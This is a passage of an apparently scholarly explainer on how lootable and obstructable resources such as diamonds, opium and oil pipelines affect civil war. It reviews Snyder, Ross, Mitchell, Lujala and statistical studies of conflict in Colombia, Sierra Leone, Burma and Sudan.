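*Stimulant or depressant?* argues that the effect of a valuable illegal crop on violence depends on enforcement and on how hard rival groups compete for the crop. Where the authorities leave farmers alone, poppy is an ordinary crop that pays well. Where the government destroys the fields, farmers lose their living and have a reason to welcome armed men who will protect the harvest, so the crop can bring rebels local support as well as money.

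### When rulers share the loot

Snyder's paper challenges the idea that lootable wealth breeds disorder. He noticed that many states that collapsed amid looting had earlier had some of the world's most durable rulers. Mobutu Sese Seko held power in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for more than thirty years, and William Tubman governed Liberia for 27. The diamonds and forests were there all along, so their presence alone couldn't explain the collapse.

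His explanation depends on who controls the income. He distinguishes four arrangements and works out how rulers and private actors, such as miners, dealers and drug traffickers, would rank them. He assumes that both want money and that rulers also want to stay in power.

| Extraction | Who gets the income | Rulers' ranking | Private actors' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Rulers alone | 1 | 4 |
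| Joint | Both, through taxes, bribes or protection money | 2 | 2 |
| None | Nobody | 3 | 3 |
| Private | Private actors alone, untaxed | 4 | 1 |

Rulers would like to monopolise a lootable resource, but they can't, for example, keep thousands of people with shovels out of riverbeds. Left alone, miners and dealers would keep all the income, which is the ruler's worst outcome. To get a share, the ruler can threaten to stop extraction altogether, by spraying coca fields from the air or closing trade routes. The threat is believable because rulers would rather nobody earned anything than let rivals grow rich enough to raise an army. The private actors share because some income is better than none. In return, the ruler can also drive out their competitors or help them launder their profits.

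A ruler who succeeds at this captures a lootable resource without extracting any of it. Snyder disagrees with Ross about contraband. He expects illegal drugs to strengthen a ruler's threat, because the United States rewards governments with money and military aid for eradicating them, and because poppies and coca grow in open fields where officials can find them. But a government exposed to American pressure, as Colombia's was, can't share the profits, and Snyder thinks this pushed it into a bloody confrontation with the cartels. Burma's generals were already isolated, so they had less to lose by sharing the profits.

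Sierra Leone is his example of such a bargain made and then broken. Siaka Stevens, who took power in 1968, wanted to take the diamond trade away from the chiefs who backed his opponents. He turned to the Lebanese dealers, who had capital and contacts abroad. Because they lacked citizenship, they couldn't run for office and had little protection from the police. Within five years the share of diamond dealing licences held by people of Lebanese descent rose from 15 to 78 percent. Stevens's paramilitaries suppressed illegal mining that bypassed the dealers. In return the dealers financed his government, paying for rice and oil imports and police barracks, and he governed for 17 years.

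The arrangement weakened as the dealers grew rich enough to hire private armies and needed Stevens less. Fearing a coup, he had cut the regular army to 2,000 soldiers in a country of 4.2 million. He then picked a weak successor, Joseph Momoh, so he could keep his business networks in retirement. Momoh took over the government but not the diamond trade, and in 1989 official diamond exports were only twelve carats, less than three grams. He couldn't pay the army, and it fell apart when the rebels of the Revolutionary United Front invaded from Liberia in 1991 and took the diamond fields.

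After Burma's army crushed student protests in the late 1980s, the generals feared that fleeing students would join the ethnic insurgents on the borders. They offered the insurgents ceasefires and tacitly let them run the drug trade in their own territory. Opium production more than doubled between 1986 and 1996, and narcotics revenue grew to over half a billion dollars a year, more than the government's official tax revenue. The military took its share through the banks and a 1990 amnesty, which raised about $100 million by letting people declare unexplained wealth for a flat 25 percent tax. Khun Sa, a drug lord under indictment in the United States, surrendered in 1996, disbanded his army and invested in hotels and a motorway.

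Snyder concludes that the opium helped to end the fighting, and that the war would probably have gone on longer without it. However, the Communist Party of Burma, the largest insurgent army, had broken up in a mutiny in 1989 after China cut back its support, so its former commanders might have accepted a ceasefire even on poorer terms. The peace was also limited because the groups kept their weapons. A ceasefire with the Kachin, one of the larger ethnic movements, collapsed in 2011, and war spread through much of the country after the 2021 coup.

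Morocco and Bolivia, both on Snyder's wider list of peaceful producers, are good examples of order alongside a lootable crop. Morocco was a monarchy and the leading exporter of hashish to Europe, and Bolivia combined a large cocaine industry with elected governments from the mid-1980s. Botswana, his example of a stable democracy built on diamonds, is a poor one because its stones come mainly from large kimberlite mines, which nobody works with hand tools and which are run by a company that the government owns jointly with De Beers. These diamonds are unlootable by Ross's definition and have high barriers to entry by Snyder's own.

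Ross's and Snyder's arguments are compatible. Ross looked at countries already at war and found rebels collecting the income from lootable resources. Snyder asks why some countries with the same resources never reach that point, or reach it only after decades. His answer rests on two detailed cases that he picked because they contrast, and he admits that nobody had collected systematic data on these bargains, which are often secret and sometimes dangerous to study. A bargain is also easier to recognise as stable after the country has stayed peaceful. He does offer predictions that researchers could check without knowing the outcome, including that bargains over crops, which regrow, should last longer than bargains over gems, which run out.

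## Obstructability

Oil is one of the least lootable resources, yet Colombian guerrillas drew an income from it for decades by threatening the pipelines that carried it to the coast. In his 2003 chapter, Ross called a resource obstructable if a few lightly armed people can block its transport, and relatively unobstructable if blocking it takes many soldiers and heavy equipment.

### Routes and locations

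Ross ranked resources mainly by how they usually travel:

| Usual transport | Resources | Obstructability |
|---|---|---|
| Small loads by air | Gems, coca, opium | Low |
| Truck or train | Copper and other minerals, timber | Moderate |
| Long above-ground pipeline | Oil, natural gas | High |

A light aircraft carrying a few kilograms of stones or cocaine can leave from any dirt strip, so an opponent has to watch every strip or shoot planes down. A logging truck needs a road, and three men with rifles can stop it, but the driver may take another road or wait for an escort. A pipeline has a single route, which everyone in the district knows, and a break anywhere along it stops the whole flow. Colombia's Caño Limón line runs 780 kilometres from an oilfield in the north-east to the Caribbean port of Coveñas. If it takes 100 soldiers to guard the four-kilometre perimeter of a square mine, guarding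 the line at the same density would take 19,500.

The ranking measures how easily someone can stop the flow, but a pipeline is also fairly easy to mend. A crew can often repair a hole within days of reaching it, whereas a railway bridge may take months to rebuild. S-RM, a security consultancy, says that after many attacks in Colombia the operator shuts off the line and waits for security forces to reinforce the area before repairs begin. A group that wants to keep a pipeline closed therefore has to keep coming back, or make the area around the break too dangerous for the repair crew.

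Location can greatly change the score. Tankers can load oil at an offshore field without it crossing land, which is why UNITA could not block the Angolan government's oil. A hostile state's navy could, but Ross's definition concerns lightly armed people. Even they can sometimes disrupt offshore production. In 2008, Nigerian militants in speedboats attacked Shell's Bonga field, about 120 kilometres out to sea, and the company temporarily shut it down. Still, Ross cites work by Lujala that linked onshore oil production to civil war but found no such link for offshore production.

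Oil from a landlocked field has to travel overland to the sea, sometimes through another country at war. Ecuador's state oil company exported 45,000 barrels a day through a pipeline in southern Colombia. According to a 2001 article from Amazon Watch, a group that campaigns alongside indigenous peoples, Colombia's FARC guerrillas bombed that pipeline 31 times in September 2000, forcing the company to suspend deliveries. Shorter routes are harder to block. The Khmer Rouge moved its timber by road, but the forests were near the Thai border, so the government in Phnom Penh had little road to block.

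### How a holdup works

A group that can't sell a resource can still profit by threatening to cut off its supply. Suppose a pipeline earns its owner $1 million a day above running costs. A bomb costs the group $5,000, closes the line for three days and causes $200,000 of damage, so each attack costs the owner $3.2 million. If the group can carry out five attacks a month, it can cost the owner $16 million while spending $25,000. Any monthly payment between those two sums would leave both sides better off than the bombing would.

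The owner's other options limit what the group can get. If guards costing $3 million a month would cut the attacks from five to one, the guards and the remaining attack would together cost the owner $6.2 million a month, so the owner would refuse to pay the group more than that. The option of hiring guards can lower the price even if the owner never uses it. Being able to wait can also lower the price, because oil that stays underground when the pipe is broken can still be sold later. An owner with cash in the bank loses less from a delay than a government that has to pay its army this month.

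The owner also has to believe that the group will attack if it isn't paid and stop if it is. A single bombing is usually enough to make the threat believable. The promise to stop is harder to believe, particularly where several armed groups operate along one line, since paying one doesn't restrain the others. The payment may also strengthen the group, so it can ask for more next year. But the group needs the oil to keep flowing, because an owner who gives up and leaves has no reason to pay anyone.

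The earlier example of Ross's arithmetic shows how a holdup changes the balance between two armies. The government had $100 million a year and the rebels $40 million. Suppose $20 million of the government's money comes from a pipeline. If the rebels bomb the line and keep it shut, the government's lead falls from $60 million to $40 million, but the rebels still have only $40 million to spend. If they extort $5 million from the government instead, the lead falls only to $50 million and they have $45 million. If the oil company pays the $5 million out of its own profits, the lead is $55 million. Bombing does more harm to the government, but extortion pays fighters' wages, and a poor rebel army will usually need the money more than the extra damage.

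### Colombia's pipelines

Ross counted 98 pipeline bombings in Colombia in 2000 and gave an estimate that rebels extorted $140 million a year. Amazon Watch gives $140 million as the total of ransoms and extortion payments to all the guerrilla groups, which had kidnapped hundreds of oil company executives and employees as well as bombing pipelines, so only part of the money came from obstructing oil. Ross's count of bombings is probably too low for the whole country, because Amazon Watch reports that attacks knocked out the Caño Limón pipeline alone at least 97 times that year, in addition to the FARC's campaign in the south. Amazon Watch still puts the guerrillas' income from oil about equal to conservative estimates of their income from cocaine and heroin.

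The National Liberation Army (ELN), the smaller of the two main guerrilla movements, gained most from this. It was close to collapse in the 1980s, when contractors for the German company Mannesmann, who were building the Caño Limón pipeline, reportedly paid it about $4 million to free four kidnapped engineers. The pipeline had not yet carried any oil, but the builders had already spent heavily and a delay was expensive. The ELN used such payments to regroup and rearm, and by 2001 it had around 7,000 members. Fifteen years of growth must have had other causes too, but it is hard to see where else a nearly defeated group in a remote province would have found $4 million so quickly.

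More bombing didn't necessarily bring the ELN more money. Between July and September 2000 it hit the pipeline 23 times in protest at Plan Colombia, a $1.3 billion American aid package. Occidental Petroleum, the company that shipped oil through the pipeline, had to declare 45 days of force majeure, which legally excuses a seller from delivering. The Nation's *War in Colombia's Oilfields* reports 170 attacks in 2001, which closed the line for seven months and cost the government $425 million in revenue and Occidental $75 million in profit. Occidental had little reason to pay protection money on a line that was shut for most of the year, so either the bargaining had broken down or the guerrillas now cared more about hurting the government, which bore 85 percent of the loss.

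The government meanwhile charged foreign oil companies a "war tax" of more than $1 a barrel and assigned a quarter of its army to guarding oil installations. Occidental spent roughly a tenth of its budget in the country on security, including direct payments to the army. After the 2001 attacks the White House asked for $100 million to protect the pipeline, mostly by training special army units. The ELN's power to stop the oil therefore brought it money and members, but also helped the government gain a foreign ally. The bombings harmed civilians too. In 1998 an ELN bomb on another pipeline set fire to the village of Machuca and killed 73 people.

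None of this ended the attacks. According to S-RM, the Caño Limón line was out of service for most of 2018, more than thirty years after the first bombings.

### Sudan and repression in advance

Sudan's government saw the same danger and acted before the rebels could use it. Its main oilfields were in the south, far from the sea, among Nuer and Dinka people it had fought on and off since the 1950s. In 1984 rebels killed three employees of Chevron, which had found the oil, and the company stopped work. In 1999 a new group of companies opened a pipeline of about 1,500 kilometres to Port Sudan. In the years around its opening, the army and allied militias bombed and burned villages near the oilfields and drove out tens of thousands of people. Ross treats this as pre-emptive repression, in which the government removed people who might later have obstructed the oil or sheltered those who did.

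A handful of people can blow up a pipe, but they need food, hiding places and news of patrols, which usually come from the people who live nearby. An empty countryside makes sabotage harder, though not impossible along 1,500 kilometres. Opponents of the government blew a hole in the new line, far to the north of the fields, within weeks of its opening. Clearing the land also ended any local claim to it, so the expulsions probably had more than one purpose. The government's war against the south was far older than the pipeline, and the government might have attacked these villages anyway. The oil seems to have changed which villages the government attacked and how much money it had to do so.

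Cases like these led Ross to his sixth hypothesis, that an obstructable resource tends to make civil wars longer and more intense. They last longer because holdup money lets the weaker side keep fighting, and they are more intense because the government fights for the route or attacks the people living along it.

The evidence on the length of wars is poor. When Ross tested several measures of resource wealth in 2006, only contraband (gems, timber and narcotics) had a robust link to how long wars lasted, and he doubted that even this link was causal. Gems and drugs are the least obstructable goods in his ranking. The test doesn't support the hypothesis, but it doesn't quite refute it either, because national figures for oil income combine offshore platforms with landlocked fields. The evidence on intensity is better. Lujala (2009), in *Deadly Combat over Natural Resources*, found that the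 most severe conflicts were secessionist wars in regions that produce oil or gas. This fits Sudan well, but it would also fit a simpler account in which both sides fight harder because they want to own the oilfield, and Lujala's comparison can't separate the two explanations.

### Coal and the power to strike

Timothy Mitchell, a political theorist and historian of the Middle East at Columbia University, has argued that the power to stop a country's fuel supply helped create mass democracy, and that the people who had this power were mostly unarmed. Morris (2017), in *How coal and oil impact democracy differently*, summarizes Mitchell's thesis as the claim that democracy comes about when the public gains "the means to withhold consent".

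*Carbon democracy* (Mitchell, 2009) begins with the route coal took. By the end of the nineteenth century, industrial countries got most of their energy from a few coalfields. The coal went to the surface and then by rail and through ports to cities, factories and power stations. This narrow route needed large numbers of workers at each junction, and if they stopped work, so did much of the economy. Miners were also hard to supervise. Usually, two men worked their own section of the seam and decided where to cut and how much coal to leave to support the roof. They grew used to this independence and fought to keep it. Between 1881 and 1905, coal miners in the United States struck about three times as often as the average for major industries.

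Strikes spread from the mines to the railways and docks, and governments made concessions. After miners' strikes in 1889, Kaiser Wilhelm II dropped Bismarck's hard line on labour and backed reforms. Mackenzie King, whom the Rockefeller family hired after the massacre of striking miners at Ludlow, Colorado, in 1914, warned that stopping mines and railways could paralyse a nation more effectively than a wartime blockade. He later became prime minister of Canada and the architect of its welfare state. Mitchell argues that the threat of such stoppages helped push owners and their political allies to accept universal suffrage and welfare programmes.

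Coal miners' power to disrupt supply also gave governments a reason to find another fuel. When Winston Churchill took over the British navy in 1911, its warships burned a high grade of coal that came only from South Wales, where the miners were on strike. Energy Transition's *McJihad* (2017) describes his move to oil as partly a way to avoid depending on them. After the Second World War, American planners used scarce steel and Marshall Plan aid to bring Middle Eastern oil to Europe, and they justified this partly by the need to weaken the miners' unions.

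Oil suited that purpose. It rises under its own pressure, so producing the same energy takes fewer workers, and they work above ground where managers can see them. Pumps and pipelines replace railway workers. Tankers, which often sail under the flags of countries with weak labour laws, carry oil across oceans and can change destination on the way. Mitchell compares the coal system to a tree, with many branches but one trunk, and the oil system to an electrical grid, in which the flow can switch to another path when one closes.

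Mitchell's history does not fully explain democracy. Norway gave all men the vote in 1898 without a coal industry. Germany had some of the largest coalfields in Europe, but its ministers answered to the Kaiser rather than parliament until the defeat of 1918. The power to strike was perhaps one of several sources of pressure, and its strength depended on how long the other side could do without coal. In 1972 British miners won a large pay rise after pickets kept fuel from the power stations and the government had to ration electricity. In 1984 the same union struck for a year and lost to a government that had stockpiled coal at the power stations and burned extra oil.

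### Pipelines against railways

Ross puts oil at the top of his ranking and minerals that travel by rail in the middle, while Mitchell holds that coal on the railways was more vulnerable than oil. Much of this disagreement comes from whether workers or armed outsiders are doing the blocking. A strike works if the owners need many workers and can't replace them quickly, which was true of coal. A pipeline needs so few workers that they have little power to stop the oil by striking, but it crosses hundreds of kilometres of open country where anyone with explosives can reach it. Replacing a railway with a pipeline therefore takes power from employees and gives some to armed outsiders. Mitchell himself describes how Palestinian rebels repeatedly blew up the pipeline from Iraq to Haifa in the revolt of 1936 to 1939, and how the British raised a force of armed Jewish settlers to help protect it.

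Ross and Mitchell also consider different victims of a disruption. Ross writes about countries at war, where an oil field often depends on a single pipeline with no alternative route. Mitchell writes about the supply of whole industrial economies, which tankers can reach by many routes. When the ELN closed Caño Limón, the Colombian treasury was badly hit, but American refineries could buy oil elsewhere. British and German coal strikes hit homes and factories in the strikers' own country, where parliament could grant their demands. This is probably one reason miners could win laws while Colombian guerrillas mostly won cash.

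How much lasting power anyone gains from obstructing oil is still disputed. Mitchell thinks the workers and movements around Middle Eastern oil never had the coal miners' ability to paralyse an energy system and build a more democratic order. His most vivid case is the K3 pumping station in Iraq, where the pipeline from Kirkuk split into branches to Haifa and Tripoli, and which supplied petrol to other pumping stations. In 1948 strikers shut it down and posted guards to stop any petrol leaving. After two weeks the company surrounded them with machine guns and armoured cars and cut off their food. They set out to march 250 kilometres to Baghdad, but the police trapped them at Fallujah and sent the leaders to prison. The ELN outlasted one government after another, because guerrillas can bomb a line and leave, whereas strikers have to stay at the site they are closing, where soldiers can find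 them. But the ELN gained only its own survival, which is much less than Mitchell's miners won.

Governments reacted to obstruction in both histories with some mixture of bargaining, force and new routes. In 1946 the American companies building a pipeline from Saudi Arabia moved its planned end from Palestine to Lebanon. When Syria's parliament then refused their terms, according to Mitchell, they had the CIA organise a coup. Whether a government bargains or represses may depend on whether it needs the people who can obstruct it. Mine owners had strikers shot, but they couldn't expel the whole workforce and still produce coal. Sudan's government could expel the farmers around its oilfields without reducing output, because the farmers didn't produce the oil. If this is right, the people in most danger are those who live next to a resource but aren't needed to produce it.

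### Why a veto is not capture

Someone who can block a pipeline can cut off the income from the oil, and may be paid not to, but can't choose the buyer, raise output or collect the sale price. A captor who holds the wells and the port keeps earning after the owner leaves, but if Occidental had abandoned Caño Limón, the ELN would have lost its income from the field. The landowners who shut Bougainville's Panguna mine had only this power to block, and so would someone who bombed a data center, because they would stop the computing without gaining the use of it.

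Several groups can each have the power to block the same pipeline, and each may expect to be paid. If the owner would abandon the pipeline rather than pay more than $6 million a month in total, three groups that each demand $3 million will get nothing, although any two of them could have been paid. Claims on captured oil don't add up in this way, because the price of each barrel goes to whoever sells it.

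Governments use the veto too, often against rebels who have taken a resource. Biafra broke away from Nigeria in 1967. When Shell-BP, the main oil company there, prepared to pay royalties to the new state, the federal government extended its naval blockade to oil tankers. South Sudan became independent in 2011 with most of the old Sudan's oil, but the only export pipelines ran north through Sudan. The two governments could not agree on a transit fee, and Sudan began taking oil from the pipelines in place of payment. In January 2012 South Sudan closed its own wells, which supplied about 98 percent of its government's revenue, and did not restart them until the following year.

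## Statistical tests on civil wars

Ross's 2003 chapter supported its hypotheses with simple counts as well as case histories. In one count, four of the eight countries that produced alluvial diamonds had civil wars. Eight countries are too few to measure the rate precisely. If each had the same independent chance of war, any true rate between about 16 and 84 percent could plausibly have produced that result. A count also can't separate the effect of diamonds from other causes of war. Sierra Leone and Liberia were poor countries with weak armies, and they might have gone to war without diamonds.

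Researchers use regression to separate such influences. They treat each country in each year as one observation, record whether a civil war began, and estimate how the chance of war changes with oil or diamond production when income, population, terrain and other conditions stay the same. Civil wars are so rare that one or two countries can decide a result. Ross counts about 90 that began between 1960 and 1999, in 5,436 country-years. Of these wars, 29 were in countries that produced at least $100 of petroleum per person, and 12 were in countries that produced at least $1 of diamonds per person.

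### Alluvial and kimberlite diamonds

In *A Diamond Curse?*, Lujala, Gleditsch and Gilmore (2005) used a new database of diamond deposits and production to test whether the kind of diamond matters. Before controlling for other causes, they found a strong relationship between diamonds, especially alluvial ones, and the outbreak of civil war. When they added diamonds to a standard model, the results were more mixed. Alluvial diamonds raised the risk of ethnic war but had no clear effect on other wars, while kimberlite diamonds made ethnic war less likely.

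Both results fit the idea that each kind of diamond is easier for a different group to capture. A government can spend the income from a kimberlite mine on soldiers or on allies in several ethnic groups. However, the production data recorded only whether a country had each kind, so a country with one small mine counted the same as Botswana, a major producer.

In his 2006 article, Ross used the value of diamonds produced per person instead and got nearly the opposite result. He tested nine measures of civil war from three datasets. Kimberlite diamonds were associated with a higher risk of war on eight of them, and alluvial diamonds only on the ninth, which covered separatist wars. The alluvial result contradicted his prediction that lootable resources would not encourage separatism.

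The new result for kimberlite depends heavily on a few countries that have both kinds of diamond. Ross multiplied the value of a country's diamonds by a yes-or-no marker for each kind, so where a country mined both, its whole output counted as both kinds. Seven of the 12 wars began in such countries: four in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), two in Russia and one in South Africa. The other five began in Angola, Liberia, Sierra Leone and the Central African Republic, which had only alluvial stones, so none began in a country with only kimberlite. The DRC has some of the world's largest alluvial diggings, and without it the kimberlite result is not statistically significant. Ross called the division between the two kinds "somewhat fragile".

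The correlation between diamonds and separatist wars is also hard to interpret. Ross found eight separatist wars in diamond-producing countries, but none of the separatist regions contained diamond wealth. Five of the wars were in India and Indonesia, which produced less than ten cents' worth of diamonds per person. The separatists were very unlikely to be fighting over diamonds, so the correlation probably reflects something else about the countries.

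The estimated effects are also modest. In Ross's model, a country with no diamonds had a 0.91 percent chance of a new civil war each year, compared with 0.98 percent for one that produced $170 of diamonds per person, roughly Namibia's level in the late 1990s. Lujala's later estimate, for alluvial diamonds only, was larger, a 40 percent increase in risk, which would raise a yearly chance of 0.91 percent to about 1.3 percent.

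Both studies found a stronger link after the Cold War. In 1982 one of 16 diamond producers was at war, and in 1999 five of 16 were. The deposits were mostly the same, but rebels without foreign sponsors needed them more. A measure of lootability that stays constant over time would not reflect this change.

### The trouble with export totals

The earliest studies measured a country's dependence on resources by its resource exports as a share of national income. This ratio can rise because a war is coming. Suppose a country earns $10 billion a year and exports $2 billion of oil, a ratio of 20 percent. Factory owners who expect a war close their plants and leave, and national income falls to $8 billion. The oil company can't move its wells, so it still exports $2 billion, and the ratio rises to 25 percent. A researcher who saw the ratio rise before the war might conclude that oil had caused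 the war.

The export figures were poor. World Bank data listed 127 countries as earning at least 1 percent of their merchandise exports from fuel in some year between 1965 and 1997. Ross found that only 85 countries had produced petroleum in that period and only 39 of them had exported it. The rest resold other countries' oil, refined imported crude or exported other fuels such as coal. The data also had gaps for Angola, Iraq, Nigeria and other major producers.

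Ross replaced the ratio with rent per person, which he calculated by multiplying the estimated rent on each unit of a mineral by the quantity produced and dividing by population. This figure barely changes when the factory sector shrinks, but it still describes the whole country. For example, India produced oil when the insurgency in Kashmir began in 1989, but none of it came from Kashmir.

Location data address that problem. Researchers linked to the Peace Research Institute Oslo mapped diamond deposits, other gemstones, and oil and gas fields, with dates of discovery and first production for many of them. Others mapped the areas where civil wars took place. Researchers can overlay the maps to check whether the rebels in a particular war had a deposit within reach, which national totals can't show.

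### Resources inside the conflict zone

In *The Spoils of Nature* (2010), Lujala found that conflicts lasted about twice as long when gemstones or hydrocarbons (oil and gas) lay inside the conflict zone. Alluvial diamonds and other gemstones lengthened conflicts, whereas kimberlite diamonds had only a weak relationship with conflict. Resources measured for whole countries had no effect on duration.

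She infers from this contrast that resources prolong conflicts mainly by helping rebels. If oil prolonged conflicts by corrupting the government or weakening the economy, an oil field a thousand kilometres from the fighting should have about the same effect as one inside the conflict zone.

Oil and gas doubled the length of a conflict even if nobody had produced any. Rebels can't tax or extort money from a field that isn't producing, so current income can't explain this result. They may be fighting for what the field will earn later, or selling rights to it in advance, though Ross found few such sales in his case studies.

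The length of a war may also affect the measure. Ross cites Halvard Buhaug and Scott Gates, who found that conflict zones tend to be larger where there are mineral deposits. Rebels may be going after the minerals, but long wars also have more time to spread, and a larger area is more likely to contain a deposit by chance. Lujala allowed for the overlap of resources and conflict in time as well as space, which reduces the problem but may not remove it, since fighters still choose where to fight.

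In her 2009 article on how deadly conflicts become, Lujala again found that national totals had no effect. Inside the conflict zone, gemstone mining and oil production were associated with more severe conflicts, and drug cultivation with less severe ones. Gems and drugs are both lootable, so lootability alone can't explain the difference. One possibility is that armed groups have reason to protect the thousands of growers that drug crops need, whereas a gem field keeps its value to whoever captures it even if the diggers flee, because others will replace them.

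Lujala (2010) also confirmed, comparing countries, that onshore oil production raises the risk of a conflict starting and offshore production does not. Money from the two should affect a government in the same way, so she attributes the difference to rebels' access to the oil. But onshore production also takes land, pollutes rivers and brings in workers from elsewhere, so her comparison would give the same result if people rebelled over the damage and never collected any money from the oil.

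Ross (2006) found that onshore oil production predicted war more reliably than offshore production. But offshore production was associated with a higher risk of wars for control of the central government, where rebels' access to the wells shouldn't matter. Ross could not fully separate the two types, because 46 countries produced both and there were no data on how much came from each. He therefore counted all of those countries' fuel income as both onshore and offshore.

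### Weak states and tempting prizes

Fearon tested the older finding about commodity exports using Collier and Hoeffler's data. They had divided 1960 to 1999 into five-year periods for 161 countries, giving 1,288 observations, but had complete information for only 750. A third of the civil wars dropped out of the analysis, mostly because the countries lacked earlier figures for economic growth. Countries heading for war are probably among the least likely to keep good statistics, so the gaps weren't random.

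In the original analysis, a country near the bottom of the range for commodity exports had a 1.1 percent chance of war within five years, and one near the top had an 11 percent chance. When Fearon used statistical estimates to fill gaps in the data, those figures became 2.3 and 7.4 percent. When he analyzed single years instead of five-year periods, the result was no longer statistically significant. If exports had no bearing on war, chance alone would produce a pattern at least that strong about 8 times in 100, above the usual limit of 5. Simple counts also showed the relationship only in countries with more than 3.5 million people.

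Rigterink describes another attempt to find a general resource effect, which tested 88 possible causes of civil war in every combination of four. None of its six measures of resource wealth had a dependable relationship with war. She also notes that databases of civil wars agree surprisingly poorly with one another, even though they are meant to record the same events.

The link to civil war was more robust for oil than for commodities in general. Fearon and David Laitin found in 2003 that countries earning more than a third of their export income from fuel had about twice the yearly risk of a new civil war. To explain the extra risk, Fearon argues that oil is a tempting prize. Like Moore, he also thinks that easy revenue leaves a country with a weaker state than others with the same income. He doubts that the extra risk comes from rebels living off oil.

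To check the first part of this account, Fearon used surveys in which investors scored 115 governments on how reliably they honoured contracts. Oil exporters scored lower than other countries with similar incomes. Ross objects that breaking contracts is a poor sign of weakness, because any government is tempted to change the terms once an oil company has sunk its money into wells. If Ross is right, the surveys partly measured how often governments captured income from the companies, and a government that can do that isn't weak in every respect.

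In *Natural Resources, Conflict, and Conflict Resolution* (2005), the political scientist Macartan Humphreys separated the two parts of the argument. War should be linked to oil reserves if rebels are attracted by future income, and to past production if oil money weakens the state. He found that past production was linked to the outbreak of war and reserves were not, which favours the weak-state account. He also found that countries with more diamonds had shorter wars, because one side was more likely to win outright. Lujala's results on gemstones inside the conflict zone suggest the opposite. Both could be right if a country's diamonds help whichever side is stronger overall, while diamonds within the rebels' reach let the weaker side keep fighting.

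Ross tested the prize explanation separately. If resource revenue attracts rebels to the capital, other government income should attract them too. He found no consistent link between civil war and either the size of government relative to the economy or the share of government revenue from non-tax sources. Wars for control of the government were associated with oil, both onshore and offshore, and with kimberlite diamonds, but he could not explain why only these kinds of income would tempt rebels.

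He found better support for the idea that resources make independence more attractive to the regions that have them. Onshore fuel was associated with separatist wars, and offshore fuel was not. Of 22 separatist wars in petroleum-producing countries, 13 were in regions that had at least some of the petroleum. The count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the country was producing more than $100 of fuel rent per person when the war began in only three of the 13 cases (Iran, Iraq and Angola). In Bangladesh, where a separatist war began in the Chittagong Hills in 1976, the figure was 52 cents. The figure for Biafra was also low, at $10, but Nigeria's oil industry was still young in 1967 and people there could expect it to grow.

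Ross's estimates of the yearly risk of a new civil war, with other conditions at their average, show how much fuel wealth might matter:

| Fuel rent per person | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.92% |
| $100 | 0.99% |
| $1,000 | 1.8% |
| $1,000, if income per person also rises by $1,000 | 1.32% |

If the risk stayed the same every year, a country with no fuel would have a 31 percent chance of at least one civil war in forty years, and a country with $1,000 of fuel per person would have a 52 percent chance. The last row accounts for richer countries having fewer civil wars. Ross estimates that oil wealth would fully offset the added danger if it raised income by $2,150 per person. Many governments fall far short of that. Nigeria's oil industry generated $231 billion in rent between 1970 and 1999, but the country's income per person fell from $264 to $250.

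These figures depend on a few wars. If researchers drop the Iranian wars of 1978 and 1979 from the data, the effect of onshore fuel stays about the same size but is no longer statistically significant. Ross could say only that the connection was likely and that small changes in the data could hide it.

How a government spends resource income may matter as much as the type of resource. *Oil and Diamonds as Causes of Civil War in sub-Saharan Africa*, by Basedau and Wegenast, compared 15 African producers between 1990 and 2008. Two conditions appeared to be necessary for civil war: low resource income per person, and substantial production of lootable resources in outlying regions. The typical producer at war also depended heavily on its resources, spent little of the income on the public or on security forces, and had tensions between communities in the producing areas. With 15 countries and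 six conditions, some patterns will appear by chance, but this one is plausible. A government with a lot of oil money per person can pay off opponents or employ enough police to stop them, as the richest Gulf monarchies do, while one with only a little may attract rebels without being able to do either.

### Price changes within countries

Comparing countries can't fully separate the effect of oil from the effects of a country's history, neighbours and rulers. Studies that compare districts within one country avoid much of this problem. They use changes in world prices, which local fighters don't control, to test whether violence changes more in districts that produce the resource than in other districts.

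Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, studied how commodity prices affected violence in almost a thousand Colombian municipalities between 1988 and 2005. Colombia exports enough coffee to affect its price, so they used price changes caused by exports from other large producers, such as Brazil and Vietnam. They estimated that the 68 percent fall in the price of coffee between 1997 and 2003 led to 18 percent more guerrilla attacks and 31 percent more paramilitary attacks in the average coffee municipality than in places that grew none. Oil had the opposite effect. As its price rose by 137 percent between 1998 and 2005, paramilitary attacks rose by 14 percent more in the average oil municipality than elsewhere.

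The coffee result matches the opportunity cost effect in the Afghan poppy districts. Oil employs few people, so a higher price gives armed groups more to steal without giving many people a better job.

Simple pipeline holdup doesn't explain the oil result, because the increase came from right-wing paramilitaries, while the groups known for bombing pipelines were the ELN and the FARC. Dube and Vargas also found that a higher oil price raised municipal revenue and was followed by more kidnappings of politicians and local leaders. Part of Colombia's oil royalties goes to local governments, and armed groups seem to have captured the money there, after the oil company had paid it.

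*On the Origins of the State* (2020), by the economist Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra, compares two minerals that small teams dig by hand in eastern DRC. His team interviewed people in hundreds of villages and mining sites to reconstruct which armed groups had been there since the 1990s and whom they taxed. Coltan, an ore used in electronics, is bulky, so miners can't hide what they produce. When its price jumped in 2000, armed groups settled at coltan mines, set up customs posts and protected the miners whose output they taxed. Gold is easy to hide, and when its price rose, armed groups didn't take control of gold mines in the same way. They moved into the villages where miners spent their earnings, taxed households and sold mining permits.

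Goods that a captor can easily smuggle, such as Sierra Leone's diamonds, are also easy for others to smuggle past him. Coltan would score lower than gold for ease of transport, but it was easier for an armed group to tax at the mine. Ease of concealment helps a captor who already holds the goods, but not one who has to collect a share from somebody else.

*Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2021) pooled 46 studies that used this kind of comparison. On average, changes in commodity prices had no effect on conflict, but the effects of different commodities ran in opposite directions. Higher prices for labour-intensive crops reduced conflict, while higher prices for oil and for minerals that artisanal miners can dig increased it. Artisanal mining is labour-intensive too, so the difference from crops may be that its output is portable and valuable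 enough for an armed group to fight over, whatever the miners earn.

Price studies also have limits. They measure how violence changes with prices, usually in places where armed groups already operate, and they can't show why some countries have such groups and others don't. If fighters move from districts without a resource to districts that have one, comparing the two also overstates the increase in violence.

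### Newer datasets

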